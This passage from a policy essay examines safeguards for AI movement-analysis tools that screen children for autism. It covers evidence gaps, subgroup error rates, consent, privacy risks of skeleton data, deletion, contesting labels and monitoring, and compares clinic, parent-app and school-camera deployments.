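A new test should also improve on what a service already does. In an Australian programme called SACS-R, health staff checked young children's social attention and communication between 12 and 24 months. Of the children they flagged, 82.6% were autistic, and the checks found 61.5% of autistic children. A further check at 42 months raised the estimated share of autistic children found to 96.1%. A test based on a single minute of movement would have to add something to repeated checks like these. In another Australian group, adding the M-CHAT questionnaire to general developmental checks did not significantly improve detection.

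Evidence can go out of date when a developer changes the pose estimator, the task or the threshold, so a clinic needs to know which version the researchers tested. Approval of one version should not automatically cover the next.

Publishing error rates for each subgroup shows whether a tool with a good average performs poorly for some children, such as girls or wheelchair users. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which UNICEF and other United Nations bodies helped to write, calls for checks against bias by gender, race, disability and language. Publication won't protect children if clinics can ignore the figures. A sensible rule would be to report the number of children tested and the margin of error beside each rate, and to withhold the score from any group in which researchers have not tested it adequately. Small groups might then wait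 years for a useful test, so public funders should pay to recruit them. Even good figures can mislead if the comparison group includes girls whose autism clinicians have missed.

### A clinician, an assessment and the child's refusal

A clinician who makes the decision can notice a sore knee, ask about medication or see that the child misunderstood the game. This safeguard fails if the clinician has no time for these checks. Carbone and colleagues found that health workers routinely skipped the follow-up interview meant to clarify a positive M-CHAT result. A busy clinician might likewise accept a movement score without checking it, particularly if the score looks precise.

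As a simple precaution, clinicians could record their own opinion before seeing the score, and their reasons if they later change it. Researchers could then compare clinicians who have the score with clinicians who don't, and include some deliberately wrong scores in recorded cases to find out how often clinicians follow them. The main studies of CAMI, SenseToKnow and adolescent gait did not test how scores influence clinicians, so there is little evidence to support a promise that "a human decides".

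The need for an assessment service has much better support. Kurmashev and Karaieva argue that children often drop out of autism services after someone has noticed a problem. The figures below come from studies with different methods, so they do not describe one group of children in one system.

| Step after a concern or positive screen | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Specialist referral in an American primary care group | 31% of children who failed a screen |
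| Recommended referrals in another primary care network | 40.2% received at least one; 3.7% received all |
| Assessment in the United Kingdom | 17.9% of services always met NICE time limits |
| Diagnosis in one NHS study | 375 days and 11.5 hours of professional time per child, on average |
| Support in the United States | 15% of autistic preschoolers received it before age two |

Delays elsewhere follow a similar pattern. *Navigating Barriers and Challenges*, a review of research in Latin America, reports that families usually first worried when their child was 18 to 24 months old. They then waited between about 13 months and three years for a specialist assessment, and some consulted as many as 11 professionals. Faster detection would do little for these families, because the parents had already noticed the problem.

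Children flagged by screening may not reach assessment services even where these exist. In an American trial, staff called family navigators guided parents after a positive screen. Fifteen of 142 children in the navigation group completed an autism evaluation, compared with 5 of 133 in the comparison group. The rate was almost three times as high with navigation, but nearly nine in ten children in that group still had no evaluation. Navigation also made little difference to whether families received support plans. A screening programme should therefore publish how many flagged children are assessed and receive help, and pause if they do not. Support should begin when a child clearly needs it, even if the diagnosis is still uncertain.

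Parental permission and respect for dissent prevent testing against a family's or child's wishes. The United Nations committee says that surveillance should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without the child's knowledge (or a parent's, for a very young child). It also says that there should be a right to object to surveillance in schools and care settings. The United Nations rapporteur considers meaningful consent in education extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

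Respecting a child's dissent means stopping the session when the child repeatedly turns away, not scoring the unfinished session, and not recording the refusal against the child. Adults can defeat this safeguard by coaxing the child to continue.

### Skeletons, deletion and reuse

Storing skeleton sequences instead of video keeps a child's face, clothes and bedroom out of a stolen file, but it does not make the child anonymous. Limb proportions, stride, posture and arm swing differ between people. Gait recognition software compares a new walk with stored walks to find the closest match, and some programs need only joint positions.

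For example, a school might store walking sequences from a class of 30 under code numbers and delete the names and videos. Someone who got hold of the file could film the same class walking to lunch, extract new skeletons and look for the closest matches. The software would have to distinguish only 30 children, which is far easier than finding one person in a city. A child with an unusual walk would probably be the easiest to identify, and a screening system is also most likely to flag that child.

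Developers can reduce this risk by adjusting every body to the same proportions or by keeping only a few summary figures, such as average arm swing. Adjusting proportions would still leave individual habits of movement in the data. Growth also reduces the risk, because a walk recorded at age seven will match the same child's walk less well at 15, but it offers no protection within the same school year. A clinic should therefore protect a skeleton sequence as it would other identifiable health data. The ITU statement recommends encryption, secure storage and regular audits for children's biometric data.

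A deletion date limits how long anyone can misuse a recording or apply a new classifier to it. It should cover the video, skeleton sequence, score and any copies held by suppliers, because deleting only the video leaves the score. Deletion is incomplete if backups remain or if the developer has already used the recording for training, since removing the file does not remove what the model learned from it.

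Deleting the video too early can make it harder for a family to challenge a score. An expert may need the video to check whether the software misplaced the child's joints, because the skeleton sequence would contain the error but not show the child's actual movements. A reasonable compromise is to keep the video securely until the time for a challenge has passed, or delete it earlier if the family asks.

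A ban on reuse prevents a school from using a restlessness score to justify detention, or an insurer from using a depression score to set prices. The United Nations committee says data collected from children for a defined purpose should serve only that purpose, unless another use would benefit the child and is carried out with transparency and consent. The ITU statement says children need protection from companies that train AI on their data without consent.

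A ban on training models with children's data is weak if the contract lets the supplier "improve its services", because that phrase could include training a new model. The United Nations rapporteur wants companies that supply schools to give up commercial confidentiality and let any third party audit their technology. Developers may object that this exposes trade secrets, but having an independent auditor inspect the system under a confidentiality agreement would address much of that concern. They may also object that a ban on training would leave their systems inaccurate for children missing from earlier data. Separate, optional research could address this, with ethics review and no effect on a child's care if the family refuses. WHO (2026) has published recommendations on ethics review and oversight for AI-related health research of this kind.

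### Removing a label and watching for errors

A right to contest a label gives families a way to stop an error from affecting the child later. The United Nations committee says children and parents should be able to see stored data, correct mistakes and delete data that an organisation holds unlawfully or unnecessarily. For decisions in education, the United Nations rapporteur says students must be able to understand the result, challenge it and have a person review it.

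When a family disputes a score, a clinician who did not make the original decision should review the recording and other evidence, because running the same software again could repeat the error. The right to a review is of little use if the review takes a year, so the school or clinic should hide the disputed score from other staff in the meantime. If the family's challenge succeeds, every organisation that received the label should remove it. A medical service may have to keep a note of the correction for safety, but a school has no such reason to keep a mistaken autism flag.

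Monitoring after release can catch errors that a trial missed or that appear after a software update. Journalism Directory's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* summarises WHO's principles, which include checking AI systems carefully during real use and making clear who is responsible if a tool causes harm. A clinic could track how many positive results its specialists confirm, how many recordings fail, and how these figures differ between groups.

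Children the test misses are harder to count because families have less reason to return after a negative result. In a general screening programme with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a random sample of 500 children who tested negative would include about four who were autistic. In a clinic where half the children are autistic, a sample of the same size would include about 100. General screening therefore needs very large follow-up studies or reliable links to later medical records, and those links create a privacy risk.

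Monitoring also fails if the company checks its own product and nobody has decided what would count as failure. Before release, the regulator or clinic should set the error rates at which use stops. An independent body should see the monitoring results.

### A clinic, a parents' app and a school camera

The three deployments below differ more in who controls the recording and what happens after a result than in their software. "Possible" means an organisation could meet the condition with enough effort, even if none has yet.

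| Safeguard | Specialist clinic | Parents' app | School camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Possible | Possible if advertising matches it | Hard to keep narrow |
| Prospective evidence | Possible | Hard across many homes and phones | Possible but very costly |
| Subgroup error rates | Possible if clinics share results | Hard without later diagnoses | Possible but very costly |
| Clinician decides | Possible | Not if parents see a label first | Not if teachers see a label first |
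| Assessment and support ready | Possible, often with a wait | Outside the company's control | Unlikely for every flagged child |
| Permission and dissent | Possible | Depends largely on the parent | Not in a shared space |
| Skeletons instead of video | Possible | Possible on the phone itself | Possible after filming everyone |
| Deletion date | Possible | Possible | Possible with outside checks |
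| No harmful reuse | Possible by contract | Weak if parents share the score | Weak once staff have the score |
| Contest and remove | Possible | Possible inside the app only | Hard once staff know |
| Monitoring | Possible | Hard without later diagnoses | Very costly for missed cases |

A specialist clinic can meet more of the conditions than other settings. Suppose a nine-year-old girl comes for an autism assessment because she struggles with friendships. The clinician speaks to her parents, observes her and writes down an initial opinion. If the girl agrees, she then plays an imitation game. Her score becomes one part of the discussion, and whether good or poor, it does not settle the assessment by itself.

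The clinic cannot yet supply prospective evidence from referred children like her, with separate results for girls. Until that evidence exists, the clinic should offer the game within a research study and should not use the score to move anyone up or down the waiting list.

A parents' app can meet some of the data conditions, perhaps better than a clinic. It could analyse the video on the phone, send nothing to the company and delete the recording straight away. But the family would then receive a result without a clinician, and the company would not learn whether the result was right. Collecting later diagnoses would let the company monitor the app's accuracy, but it would have to hold more health data.

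Early results from ASDetect, an app that helps parents look for signs of autism, are hard to interpret. In its pilot, 84% of the children it flagged were autistic. But Kurmashev and Karaieva report that 71% of parents in the evaluation already had concerns about their child's development, so the 84% figure would probably be lower among families with no concerns.

A movement app should never report "no signs of autism" to a worried parent, who may then cancel an appointment. It is safer to advise parents to see a doctor about any lasting concern, whatever the score, but then the score may add little. The developer would need to show that families who use the app get a useful assessment sooner than families who receive a simple checklist and the same advice. Without that evidence, an app that helps parents save examples of behaviour for a doctor is more defensible than one that returns a label.

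Better software cannot make a school camera meet all the conditions for use on children. A child cannot refuse monitoring without leaving the shared space, and the school can later use the same camera for discipline. If a family successfully challenges a flag, teachers who saw it cannot be made to forget it. If the system inferred emotions, the school would also be subject to the European Union's ban on doing so, where that law applies.

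The number of referrals would be a problem even under generous assumptions. In a school of 600 pupils, about 19 of them autistic, a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 132 children. At 11.5 professional hours each, assessing them all would take about 1,500 hours, close to a year's work for one full-time specialist. A service already missing its time limits could do this only by delaying other children's assessments.

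Some pupils have no adult who will seek an assessment for them, as supporters of school screening point out, and removing the camera does not solve that. A school can train staff to notice persistent difficulties, talk to the child and family, and offer a private appointment with a nurse or psychologist. It can also start practical help, such as a quieter place to work, without waiting for a diagnosis. If researchers later show that a movement task improves decisions about which pupils to refer or help, the school could host voluntary sessions run by a health service, with results shared with the clinician and family but not with teachers. A camera that scores every child in a corridor or playground should remain prohibited even if its accuracy improves.
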